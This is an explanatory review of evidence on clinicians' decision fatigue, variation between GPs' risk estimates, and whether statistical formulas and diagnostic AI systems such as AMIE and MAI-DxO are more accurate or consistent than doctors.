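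Newer explanations of decision fatigue do not assume that a mental resource runs out. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) describe one in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. A clinician making a hard decision has to gather information, weigh the options and imagine what will follow. Prolonged effort makes people tired or bored, possibly because their attention could be better used elsewhere. Further effort then feels more burdensome, so they gather less information and rely more on what they already believe. This last step comes from rational inattention theory in economics, which assumes that people weigh the benefit of further information against the mental effort of getting it. A tired GP who usually blames breathlessness on chronic lung disease might then ask fewer of the questions that could point to cancer.

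Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, interviewed 19 hospital doctors, most of whom described becoming mentally exhausted during shifts. They said they put off laborious tasks that could wait, but still coped with emergencies, where they could follow familiar routines. Interviews can show how tired doctors feel and what they believe they do, but not whether their decisions get worse.

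The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings. Danziger and colleagues found that judges were much more likely to grant parole early in the day or after a food break. The order of the cases seemed to be random. The researchers saw refusing parole as the easier choice because it keeps things as they are. According to Andersson and colleagues, critics argued mainly that the effect was overestimated, an unpublished replication found a weaker one, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

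### Patterns over the clinic day

Much of the evidence that doctors' decisions change during the day comes from American primary care. Linder and colleagues (2014) studied antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory infections, where tired doctors might prescribe more because writing a prescription can be easier than persuading a patient to go without one. *Time of Day is Associated with Opioid Prescribing for Low Back Pain* (Philpot, Khokhar and colleagues, 2018) reports that patients in Linder's study were significantly more likely to get antibiotics in the third and fourth hours of a four-hour clinic session than in the first.

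Philpot and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2,772 visits for low back pain at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2015. Doctors and other clinicians prescribed opioids at 19.8% of the visits. After adjustment for differences between patients and clinicians, the odds of a prescription were 60% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first, and 41% higher between 2pm and 5pm than before 11am. A simple comparison of mornings with afternoons showed no significant difference.

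Cancer screening takes effort to discuss and is easy to postpone. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, studied patients due for screening at 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They left out visits for acute illness and compared each clinician's appointments at different hours. Clinicians ordered breast screening for 63.7% of eligible women at 8am, 48.7% at 11am, 56.2% at noon and 47.8% at 5pm. For bowel screening, the rate fell from 36.5% at 8am to 23.4% at 5pm.

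The missed orders still had an effect a year later, when 33.2% of the women with 8am appointments had completed breast screening, compared with 17.8% of those with 5pm appointments.

The partial recovery around midday is less clear after adjustment. The adjusted odds of a bowel screening order were 36% lower at 11am than at 8am and 44% lower at noon, then rose somewhat in the early afternoon. A lunch break could explain the recovery, by restoring the doctor's energy or by giving a clinic that is running late a chance to catch up.

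The largest reported effect comes from hospital care. In *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making*, Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues (2019) studied a Swedish orthopaedic clinic where patients' appointment times were plausibly random. The odds that a surgeon would schedule an operation fell by 10.5% with each further patient. According to Linköping University (2019), where the researchers worked, surgeons scheduled operations for 40.2% of patients seen early in a shift and 21.7% of those seen near the end. The paper's abstract gives a larger difference of 33 percentage points between patients seen first and those seen towards the end of a shift.

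The study covered only eight surgeons and 848 appointments, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. It also doesn't show which decisions were right. Surgeons may have put off operations that patients needed, or been too ready to operate early in the shift.

### Mixed results from general practice

Maier and colleagues tested whether fatigue affects several kinds of prescribing. They used records of 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian GPs between 2013 and 2016, excluding days when a GP recorded fewer than ten. They used the patient's place in the day's list as their measure of fatigue.

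The researchers expected tired GPs to choose whatever took less effort. That would mean prescribing more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (drugs for anxiety and insomnia), because patients often want immediate relief. It would also mean prescribing fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs, because the GP has to remember prevention during a visit about something else and then persuade the patient. The researchers repeated the analysis on records from 2000 to 2003.

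| Drug | Expected change | Change in odds after 15 more patients, 2013–2016 | Result in 2000–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Rise | 8.7% higher | Similar rise |
| Opioids | Rise | No significant change | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines | Rise | 6.3% lower | No significant change |
| Statins | Fall | 21.9% lower | Similar fall |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fall | 25.0% lower | Similar fall |

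Three of the five predictions held in both periods. The fall in benzodiazepine prescribing contradicted the prediction, and seems to have come from the very end of the longest days. Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules may make opioids an exceptional choice rather than a default. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The changes in odds are modest in practice. Fifteen patients is about an average day's list in these records. If a GP prescribed antibiotics to 12% of patients at the start of the day, an 8.7% rise in the odds would bring this to about 13%. A statin prescribing rate of 3.6% would fall to about 2.9%. The unadjusted difference for antibiotics is larger, as GPs prescribed them to 10% of first patients and 16.6% of fortieth patients. But only GPs with very long lists see a fortieth patient, and those GPs may prescribe more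 antibiotics all day.

Antibiotic prescribing also rose most between the first five patients and the next five, and more slowly after that, which is odd for an effect that is supposed to build up. GPs differed in how much their prescribing changed. Similarly, *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* found significant differences between the first and last hours for only a minority of the 20 American outpatient doctors it studied.

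Military clinics provide many more records but no clearer answer. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about two million appointments with 317 doctors who treated Israeli soldiers between 2015 and 2019. The doctors gave sick leave at 12.4% of appointments in the hour from 8am and 8.0% in the hour from 4pm. Emergency department referrals rose from 2.3% at 8am to 3.0% at noon, dropped to 2.4% at 1pm and returned to 3.0% by 4pm.

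The researchers attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but the hourly comparisons did not adjust for patients' symptoms, and soldiers who wake up ill have good reason to come early. Gutman and colleagues also tracked antibiotics for upper respiratory infections and spinal X-rays for back pain because they expected fatigue to affect both, but neither showed a consistent trend. The antibiotic rate was 9.7% at 8am and 8.8% at 4pm, whereas Linder's study had found a rise.

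Fatigue might also accumulate over several days. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 American hospital doctors over 1,306 working days. It looked for events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other or giving a possibly unnecessary blood transfusion. These events did not become significantly more likely as doctors worked more days in a row. The confidence interval ran from about 5% lower to 9% higher odds for each extra day, so a gradual effect is still possible.

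The number of patients did matter in that study, with each additional patient raising the odds of an event that day by 10.7%. Kruer and colleagues see this as a sign that heavy workloads threaten care, but most of the increase could arise simply because more patients mean more chances for an event. An event occurred on 22.8% of days, and the typical doctor had 13 patients. If every patient carried the same small chance of an event, a fourteenth would raise the day's odds by about 9% even if the doctor's decisions were just as good.

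### What else changes during the day

A GP's patients at five o'clock may differ from those at nine. People with long-term conditions might book routine reviews in the morning, while people who fall ill that day take whatever appointments are left. This could raise antibiotic prescribing and lower statin prescribing in the afternoon even if the GP's judgement stayed the same. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other characteristics, but they had no data on which appointments were booked in advance.

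*Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) gives direct evidence that patients seen later in the day differ from those seen earlier. The study covered 678,319 American primary care appointments for new pain, all booked more than 48 hours ahead. Among each doctor's first six patients of the day, 30.1% had no chronic condition, compared with 37.2% among the thirteenth to twenty-first.

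After adjustment for such differences, doctors prescribed opioids at 4.0% of their first three appointments and 5.3% of their nineteenth to twenty-first. Neprash and Barnett also compared appointments that began at the same hour but ran late by different amounts. The opioid prescribing rate was 4.4% when the doctor was less than ten minutes behind and 5.2% when the doctor was an hour or more behind. Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers and referrals for physiotherapy showed no similar pattern. Lateness therefore seems to affect opioid prescribing even at the same time of day. Because delays build up over the day, researchers who record only the time or the patient's place in the list may mistake hurry for fatigue. A doctor who is running late may make the same choice as a tired one, but a shorter list or a gap for catching up would help the late doctor more than a rest would.

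The end of the day can also change which decision is sensible. In *Prescribing antibiotics to 'at-risk' children with influenza-like illness in primary care*, GPs discussed a hypothetical child who came in on a Friday evening. One said that on a Friday morning she could see the child again after a few hours, but that this was harder on a Friday evening if she was not working on Saturday. Another said that he prescribed more readily on Friday evenings and got "rid of the patient that much more quickly". Someone reading the prescription records could not tell these two reasons apart.

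Access to other services matters too. *What out-of-hours antibiotic prescribing practices are contributing to antibiotic resistance*, a review of evening and weekend care, describes a study in which most antibiotic prescriptions came on weekdays between 4pm and 8pm. It suggests that some patients may have been at work earlier or unable to get a same-day appointment with their own GP.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as fatigue. They can measure it by hour, by place in the list or by time since a break, and can compare mornings with afternoons or first hours with last. This choice can change the result, as in Philpot's opioid study, where two ways of dividing the same day gave a significant result and a third did not. The prediction is flexible as well. Gutman and colleagues attributed a fall in sick leave to fatigue, but if sick leave had risen, someone could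 have argued that tired doctors were giving soldiers what they asked for.

This flexibility makes it hard to interpret a count of positive studies. Schiessl and colleagues cite a review of 82 studies. Of those that tested for decision fatigue quantitatively, 45% reported significant associations with clinical decisions. Some of these positive results may have arisen because the researchers happened to choose a measure that showed an association.

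### A test fixed in advance

The study by Andersson and colleagues avoids most of these problems, although it concerns nurses, not GPs. Two of the researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had also worked on the study of orthopaedic surgeons. The new study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They had developed the plan on an earlier set of 203,100 calls.

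The new data covered 231,076 calls to 174 specialist nurses at 1177, Sweden's telephone health advice service. For each call, the nurse rates how soon the patient needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". Nurses handle about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, and half the calls last less than seven minutes. The work is repetitive but needs clinical judgement.

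Morning and afternoon shifts overlap between 1pm and 5pm, creating a natural experiment. Calls during this period go to whichever nurses are available, in a nearly random order. The morning nurses had by then worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups were answering the same kinds of calls at the same time, so any difference between their ratings is unlikely to come from the patients. The researchers also compared nurses' last five calls before a break with their first five after it.

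They fixed two hypotheses in advance:

- tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating they most often gave to that type of call
- tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a patient to be seen is a safe choice that saves further questioning

The data supported neither hypothesis. In the shift comparison, the odds of choosing the default were 7% higher for the nurses who had worked longer, with a 95% credible interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Their urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. In the comparison around breaks, nurses chose their default slightly less often before a break than after it and gave slightly lower ratings, both the opposite of what was predicted.

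Andersson and colleagues summarised the evidence with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. A value of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and the researchers had set 10 as their standard for conclusive evidence. All four tests gave values above 22 in favour of no effect.

These Bayes factors make the evidence for no effect look stronger than the estimates do. A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed under the alternative hypothesis, and in this study those included very large effects, some bigger than the whole urgency scale. With such an alternative, the Bayes factor can easily favour "no effect" when the real effect is small. The difference in urgency between the shifts was in the predicted direction, and its credible interval only just included zero. If the alternative had been based on effects of roughly the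 size the study was designed to detect, the Bayes factor for that comparison would have been close to 1.

The intervals are more informative. They are consistent with a rise in urgency of up to about 0.15 of a point after most of a shift, but not with a large one. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect half the size of the one in the surgeons' study, and it had a very good chance of doing so.

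In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am, 19.3% at around 6pm and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this probably reflects the kinds of calls that come in at different times and the opening hours of primary care clinics. A study that used time of day as its only measure could have reported the rise as decision fatigue.

The result does not rule out an effect in doctors. A GP examines patients, negotiates with them and chooses among many possible tests and treatments, while the nurses chose one of five ratings using decision-support software that guided them through the symptoms and might have kept their judgements steady. The researchers also had no reports of how tired the nurses felt, and had to infer breaks from gaps between calls. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier study of another medical helpline in which nurses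 became more cautious the longer they had gone since their last break, so the effect may also depend on how a service works.

The study also did not test whether the ratings were correct. If tired nurses had rated some calls too high and others too low, the average might have stayed the same while their judgement got worse. A consistent forecast would be most useful for reducing that kind of scatter. To detect it, researchers would need to know the right answer or show clinicians the same case twice.

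### Night work and lost sleep

A doctor who has lost a night's sleep might decide badly from the first patient onwards, so studies of clinic hours are a poor guide to the effects of lost sleep. Evidence on sleep and GPs' decisions is scarce, and the closest studies come from hospitals.

*Determinants of antibiotic prescriptions in a large cohort of children* reports that children assessed during night shifts in a children's emergency department had lower odds of getting antibiotics than those assessed at other times. If tired doctors prescribed to save effort, one would expect the opposite. But the study did not measure how much the doctors had slept, and children who come to hospital at night may have different illnesses.

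Studies of surgeons have better information on night work, but they measure patient outcomes rather than surgeons' decisions. Harvard Medical School's *Effect of Physician Fatigue on Subsequent Day Surgeries* describes an analysis of 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 surgeons. In 13,098 of them, the surgeon had also operated the night before. The adjusted rate of death in hospital or major complications was 5.9% in both groups.

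An earlier study had a similar result. *Surgeons' late-night work doesn't cause patients harm, study says* (Gillespie, 2015) reports that patients did no worse in the short term if their doctor had worked between midnight and 7am before a daytime operation. The study covered 1,448 surgeons, according to HealthDay. One of its researchers, Baxter, told the outlet that night work probably does affect surgeons, but that they limit the harm by regulating themselves. An exhausted surgeon may be able to postpone an operation, but a GP with a full waiting room has less freedom to postpone appointments, so these results may understate the harm from fatigue in general practice.

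### How large is the effect for GPs?

The evidence suggests that making decisions all day has at most a small effect on GPs' average decisions. In the Australian study, which is the most relevant, GPs wrote roughly one more antibiotic prescription per 100 patients at the end of an average day than at the start. The American opioid study found a difference of 1.3 prescriptions per 100 appointments. Running late or differences between patients probably explain part of both figures, so fatigue alone may account for less.

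Changes are larger in preventive care. The fall in breast screening orders from 63.7% to 47.8% would matter to patients whatever the cause, and a practice could respond with reminders or longer appointments without knowing whether fatigue caused it. But screening is easy to leave for another visit, and a GP may be less willing to postpone a decision about a patient with weight loss and weeks of loose bowels. None of these studies measured how GPs' urgent cancer referrals change over the day.

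Differences between GPs are much larger than these changes within a day. In Maier's results, a GP one standard deviation above average in prescribing antibiotics has about twice the average GP's odds of prescribing them at the start of the day. Seeing 15 more patients raises the odds by less than a tenth.

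## Are statistical forecasts more accurate than doctors' own estimates?

A consistent forecast will help patients only if it is also at least as accurate as their doctors' own estimates. Psychologists have compared clinicians with statistical formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. However, few of those comparisons were made under conditions much like those in general practice.

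### From Meehl to the meta-analyses

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the question in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts of a case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into a forecast, so any two people who apply it get the same answer. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the clinicians, or more accurate.

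By 1989 there were nearly 100 such studies, and Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. Clinicians were almost never more accurate than the formulas. For a fair comparison, the reviewers required that the clinician and the formula use the same information, and that researchers test the formula on cases they had not used to build it. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's work on telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones with a personality questionnaire. Judges who read the patients' scores were right 62% of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67% of the time. A rule that just added and subtracted five of the scores was right 70% of the time.

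In another of their examples, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did. The pathologists had noticed features that mattered, and the formula depended on their observations, but they were poor at combining those observations into an overall judgement.

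Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) then combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies and clinicians in eight, with little difference in the other 65. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the patient is the doctor's main advantage.

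Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) found 67 studies in mental health that compared statistical predictions with clinicians' own. In the 48 most rigorous comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate, and clinicians did better in about one comparison in ten.

Formulas have an advantage partly because they weigh the same facts in the same way every time. But the two methods tied in nearly half of Grove's studies, so nobody can assume that a particular formula will beat a particular group of doctors. In the few studies that tested diagnostic rules and doctors' judgement on the same patients, the rules were rarely superior. Usually one method ruled out disease in more patients but also missed more of those who had it, probably because the rule and the doctors were applying different thresholds.

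### Doctors' estimates are often too high

Primary care clinicians tend to overestimate the probability of disease. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American clinicians, most of them doctors, to estimate the chance of disease in four common scenarios, before a test and again after a positive result. The researchers then compared these estimates with ranges from published evidence.

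| Possible disease | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

For breast cancer, most of the clinicians' error was in their estimate of the risk before the test, which was about twenty times too high. They interpreted the mammogram itself reasonably well. At the midpoints of the evidence ranges, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by about 25, which would raise a 5% risk to about 57%, close to the clinicians' 50%.

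In the heart scenario, by contrast, a positive test multiplies the odds by only about 2.5, which would raise the clinicians' 10% starting estimate to about 22%. They answered 70%, so they also trusted the test far too much. A risk forecast could have given them a better starting estimate in both scenarios, but it would not have stopped them from putting too much trust in the heart test.

Doctors seldom have to put a number on their suspicions, so some of their high estimates may come from inexperience with percentages. A doctor who writes 50% may mean little more than that the patient needs a biopsy. High estimates also do not necessarily lead to too many referrals. In the vignette study of lung cancer, English GPs referred fewer than half of the patients whose risk was above the threshold.

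### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the forecast, because the injury will keep him at home and is too rare for the formula to include.

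The man with loose bowels could also have a "broken leg". He might tell his GP that a private clinic gave him a full colonoscopy last month and found nothing. QCancer has no field for colonoscopy results, so the GP would have good reason to think that 4.65% is much too high.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose the model lacks a decisive fact about one patient in 100, and a GP overrules it for ten. Even if the GP catches the real exception, the other nine patients may end up with worse estimates. For instance, weight loss after a bereavement can look like an exception, but some bereaved people have cancer, and the records used to build the model will have included bereaved people.

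### Gut feelings about cancer

Much of what a GP notices is less definite than a clear colonoscopy. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer in primary care* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 articles and found that GPs often felt a patient was unwell before they suspected cancer in particular. They were reacting to non-verbal cues as well as symptoms.

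When GPs recorded a gut feeling, the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high (odds ratio 4.24, 95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). If 2% of patients who prompted no gut feeling had cancer, that would imply about 8% among those who prompted one, well above NICE's 3% referral threshold. The feelings were more predictive when GPs were more experienced and knew the patient better. This is one of the few signs that experience helps GPs recognise cancer, and a vignette study could not have detected it.

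But the odds ratio does not show that gut feelings add anything to a calculator. A GP may feel uneasy about a patient because he is 68, smokes and has lost weight, all of which QCancer already counts. A gut feeling may also lead to the test that finds the cancer, while a similar cancer goes undetected for longer in a patient whose GP was not worried. To find out whether gut feelings add information, researchers need to compare patients who match on every factor the calculator counts.

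### A test for what the score leaves out

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to do this. They start from an invented example in which the less accurate judge has more information. An outcome *Y* depends on two facts about the patient, *X* and *U*, and on chance:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + chance

A formula has the exact value of *X* but no record of *U*. A doctor notices both, but only registers whether each is above or below average (+1 or −1), and is also a little erratic:

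doctor's estimate = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + chance

The formula can easily be more accurate overall, because it uses *X* precisely. But the doctor's rough estimate contains some information about *U* that no formula based on *X* can supply. Someone who compared the two only on accuracy would discard that information.

The test looks for such information in real decisions:

1. Find pairs of patients whose entries in the score are identical.
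2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions about these patients turned out to be wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, so that each patient may get the decision the doctor made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing many times. If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the score, the real decisions should contain about as many errors as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions are almost always better, the doctors were using something the score lacks.

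Alur and colleagues applied the test to hospital doctors, not GPs. Their data covered 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to emergency departments in an American hospital system. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates these patients' risk from nine items, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or had to come back into hospital within 30 days.

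Judged only by the share of correct decisions, the score was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60%. A cut-off of 7 would have raised this to 79%, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, which few doctors would accept. The doctors sent home only about 1% of those patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would have been as safe as the doctors' decisions, but with slightly more needless admissions. Whether the score was better therefore depends on how many extra missed cases someone would accept in return for fewer admissions.

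The swapping test gave a clearer result. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries. In most pairs, a swap changed nothing because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times. With no extra information, they would have been right about 22 times, and the chance of being right 42 or more times by luck is less than one in ten billion.

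The doctors evidently knew something that was not in the score. For example, they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine items. But a better score could include blood thinners, so the test does not show that only a doctor can provide the information missing from the nine items.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes, which would favour the doctors in the comparison. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure that makes the admission look correct, while a similar patient at home may recover without one, which makes the discharge look correct too. Alur and colleagues think this is a limited problem here, because they could see which patients came back and a specialist usually decided on the procedure.

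A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), found that doctors' decisions still predicted bad outcomes among patients with the same total score, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off for admission. That comparison is less exact because patients can reach the same total in different ways.

An equivalent test for QCancer would pair patients with the same QCancer entries, only one of whom the GP referred, and record which of them turned out to have cancer. It would need far more patients than the bleeding study, because about 42% of the bleeding patients had a bad outcome, whereas at a 3% risk of cancer, neither patient in nearly every pair would have cancer.

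### Why many comparisons are unfair

Dawes, Faust and Meehl insisted that the doctor and the model have the same information, which made experiments cleaner but less like medical practice. In a real consultation, the model is at a disadvantage because it has only what someone has coded, while the GP always has more. However, the model also benefits from the GP's judgement. A worried GP is more likely to ask about weight and record the answer, so the forecast may partly reflect that worry.

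Vignette studies put doctors at a disadvantage. GPs reading about an invented patient cannot examine him or notice that he looks much worse than he did in the spring. They also have to answer immediately, whereas in practice they often ask a patient to come back in two weeks to see what has changed.

The comparison favours the model most when researchers treat the model's own score as the truth. If they mark GPs' estimates against QCancer, any disagreement counts as the GP's error. Suppose QCancer gives a 2% risk to a group of patients of whom 4% actually have cancer. A GP who estimates 4% is right, but the study will record an overestimate. This is a realistic concern, because Hippisley-Cox and Coupland found that QCancer's risks were too low for most cancers. The two vignette studies of referral have a similar weakness, since they also judged GPs against calculated risks.

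In a fairer comparison, GPs would estimate each patient's risk of cancer as a percentage at the end of a real consultation. Researchers would run the model on the records as they stood at that moment, then wait to see who was diagnosed. The study would have to be large, and the GPs would have to give their estimates before seeing the model's.

### General AI models against physicians

Newer AI systems work in ordinary language, so they can use a patient's own account as well as coded entries, and can ask for whatever is missing. In tests on written cases, they now beat doctors by wide margins.

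MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, asks questions and orders tests step by step before settling on a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed about 80% correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20% on a sample of the cases and ordered more expensive tests. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also outperformed generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed study, again in simulation and at lower estimated cost.

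A GP's patients are very different from the cases published in journals. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, and each one has a definite diagnosis. Many people who see a GP have something minor that goes away before anyone identifies it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial that used written cases to test diagnostic reasoning. Doctors scored 74% without AI, and the AI model GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 76%, so access to an accurate model does not necessarily make doctors as accurate as the model.

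Google's system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, it managed the care of simulated patients over several visits. Its plans for tests and treatment were at least as good as those of primary care physicians in every area.

With real patients, the physicians did better in two areas. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) studied 98 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston for *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, published in *The Lancet* that October. Each patient chatted with the AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched in case something went wrong. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis.

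AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in about 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. Other doctors rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the physicians without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the physicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

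The physicians' judgements were not independent of AMIE's, because they received the chat transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that, among physicians who read the transcript and answered a questionnaire, the chat may have changed their approach in more than half of cases. The physicians also met the patients, which AMIE could not do.

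The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE either. In 52 cases no test had confirmed it, so it often depended on the physician's own conclusion. If AMIE's list had influenced that conclusion, AMIE's measured accuracy would be too high. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed, which is consistent with such influence, but untested complaints may also be easier to diagnose.

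The study was mainly designed to test whether such chats were safe and workable. It had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Hits Radio reports that the researchers concluded the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, called for larger, independent comparisons with current care. She also argued that the knowledge GPs build up of their patients over years is important in diagnosis. A study of chats before single appointments cannot test that, especially as many of the Boston patients saw whichever physician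 was free.

### Naming a disease and forecasting a risk

AMIE's task is also different from QCancer's. AMIE is designed to identify the condition that best explains a patient's symptoms, while QCancer estimates how likely cancer is, even when another condition is much more likely.

Among 1,000 men like the man with loose bowels, 46 or 47 would have bowel cancer. A system that named a harmless condition first for every man could be right most of the time and still miss all of these cancers. If it included bowel cancer in a list of seven possibilities for every man, it would miss none, but the list would not help a GP decide whom to refer. The GP needs a well-calibrated probability to compare with a threshold. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first three suggestions does not measure calibration.

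One doctor later rated a Boston conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. Cancer can reasonably appear on such a list whether its probability is one in three or one in 300, but the two probabilities mean very different things to a patient.

AMIE chooses its questions based on which diagnoses seem likely and what information is still missing. A chat before the appointment could therefore improve a risk forecast just by revealing the man's weight loss.

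A conversational system could also produce its own forecasts. AMIE already assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses, and Brodeur and colleagues extracted them to study how its reasoning developed during a chat. But 98 patients are far too few to check whether a stated 3% risk of bowel cancer is accurate, since even if all of them had that risk, only about three would have the disease.

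## Can a consistent algorithm offset variation between doctors?

One GP might put the cancer risk of the man with loose bowels at 2% and another at 10%, but QCancer gives both of them 4.65%. The argument that this consistency makes doctors more accurate has five premises:

1. GPs who see the same patient give different estimates of the risk.
2. This scatter adds to their total error, even if their estimates are right on average.
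3. A fixed formula gives the same estimate whenever it gets the same entries.
4. The formula's own error is smaller than the GPs' total error.
5. GPs who see the formula's estimate move their own towards it.

If all five are true, GPs who see the forecast will estimate risk more accurately. They may still disagree about whom to refer.

### How scatter adds to error

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Kahneman and his co-authors express it as:

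mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared gaps between each GP's estimate and the true risk. Bias is the average gap before squaring, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. The formula works because each GP's error is the group's average error plus that GP's deviation from the group's average estimate. These deviations add up to zero, so the cross-terms cancel, leaving only the squared bias and the squared noise.

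Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He suspected that noise is often a bigger source of error than bias. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the idea to radiotherapy, splits noise² into level noise² and pattern noise², and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. If every doctor used the estimate from one fixed formula, the estimates would have none of these kinds of noise.

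Suppose a patient's true risk is 4%. A group of GPs estimate it at 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Algorithm A always gives this patient 1%, and Algorithm B always gives 12%.

| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs alone | 8% | 4 | 6 | 16 + 36 = 52 |
| Algorithm A | 1% | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| Algorithm B | 12% | 8 | 0 | 64 |
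| Each GP averaged with A | 4.5% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 |
| Each GP averaged with B | 10% | 6 | 3 | 36 + 9 = 45 |

Algorithm B is perfectly consistent but less accurate than the GPs, so consistency alone does not make an algorithm better than a GP. Averaging the GPs' estimates with either algorithm's halves the noise, because each GP's estimate moves halfway towards the same number. Averaging with A also removes nearly all the bias, but only because the GPs were too high and A was too low. If A had been 3 points too high, the error after averaging would have been 21.25. Even averaging with B makes the GPs' estimates slightly more accurate.

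An equal split is not necessarily best. If the GPs' estimates counted for a quarter and A's for three-quarters, the error would fall to about 3.8, which is lower than for either alone. But working out those weights requires already knowing the size and direction of the errors.

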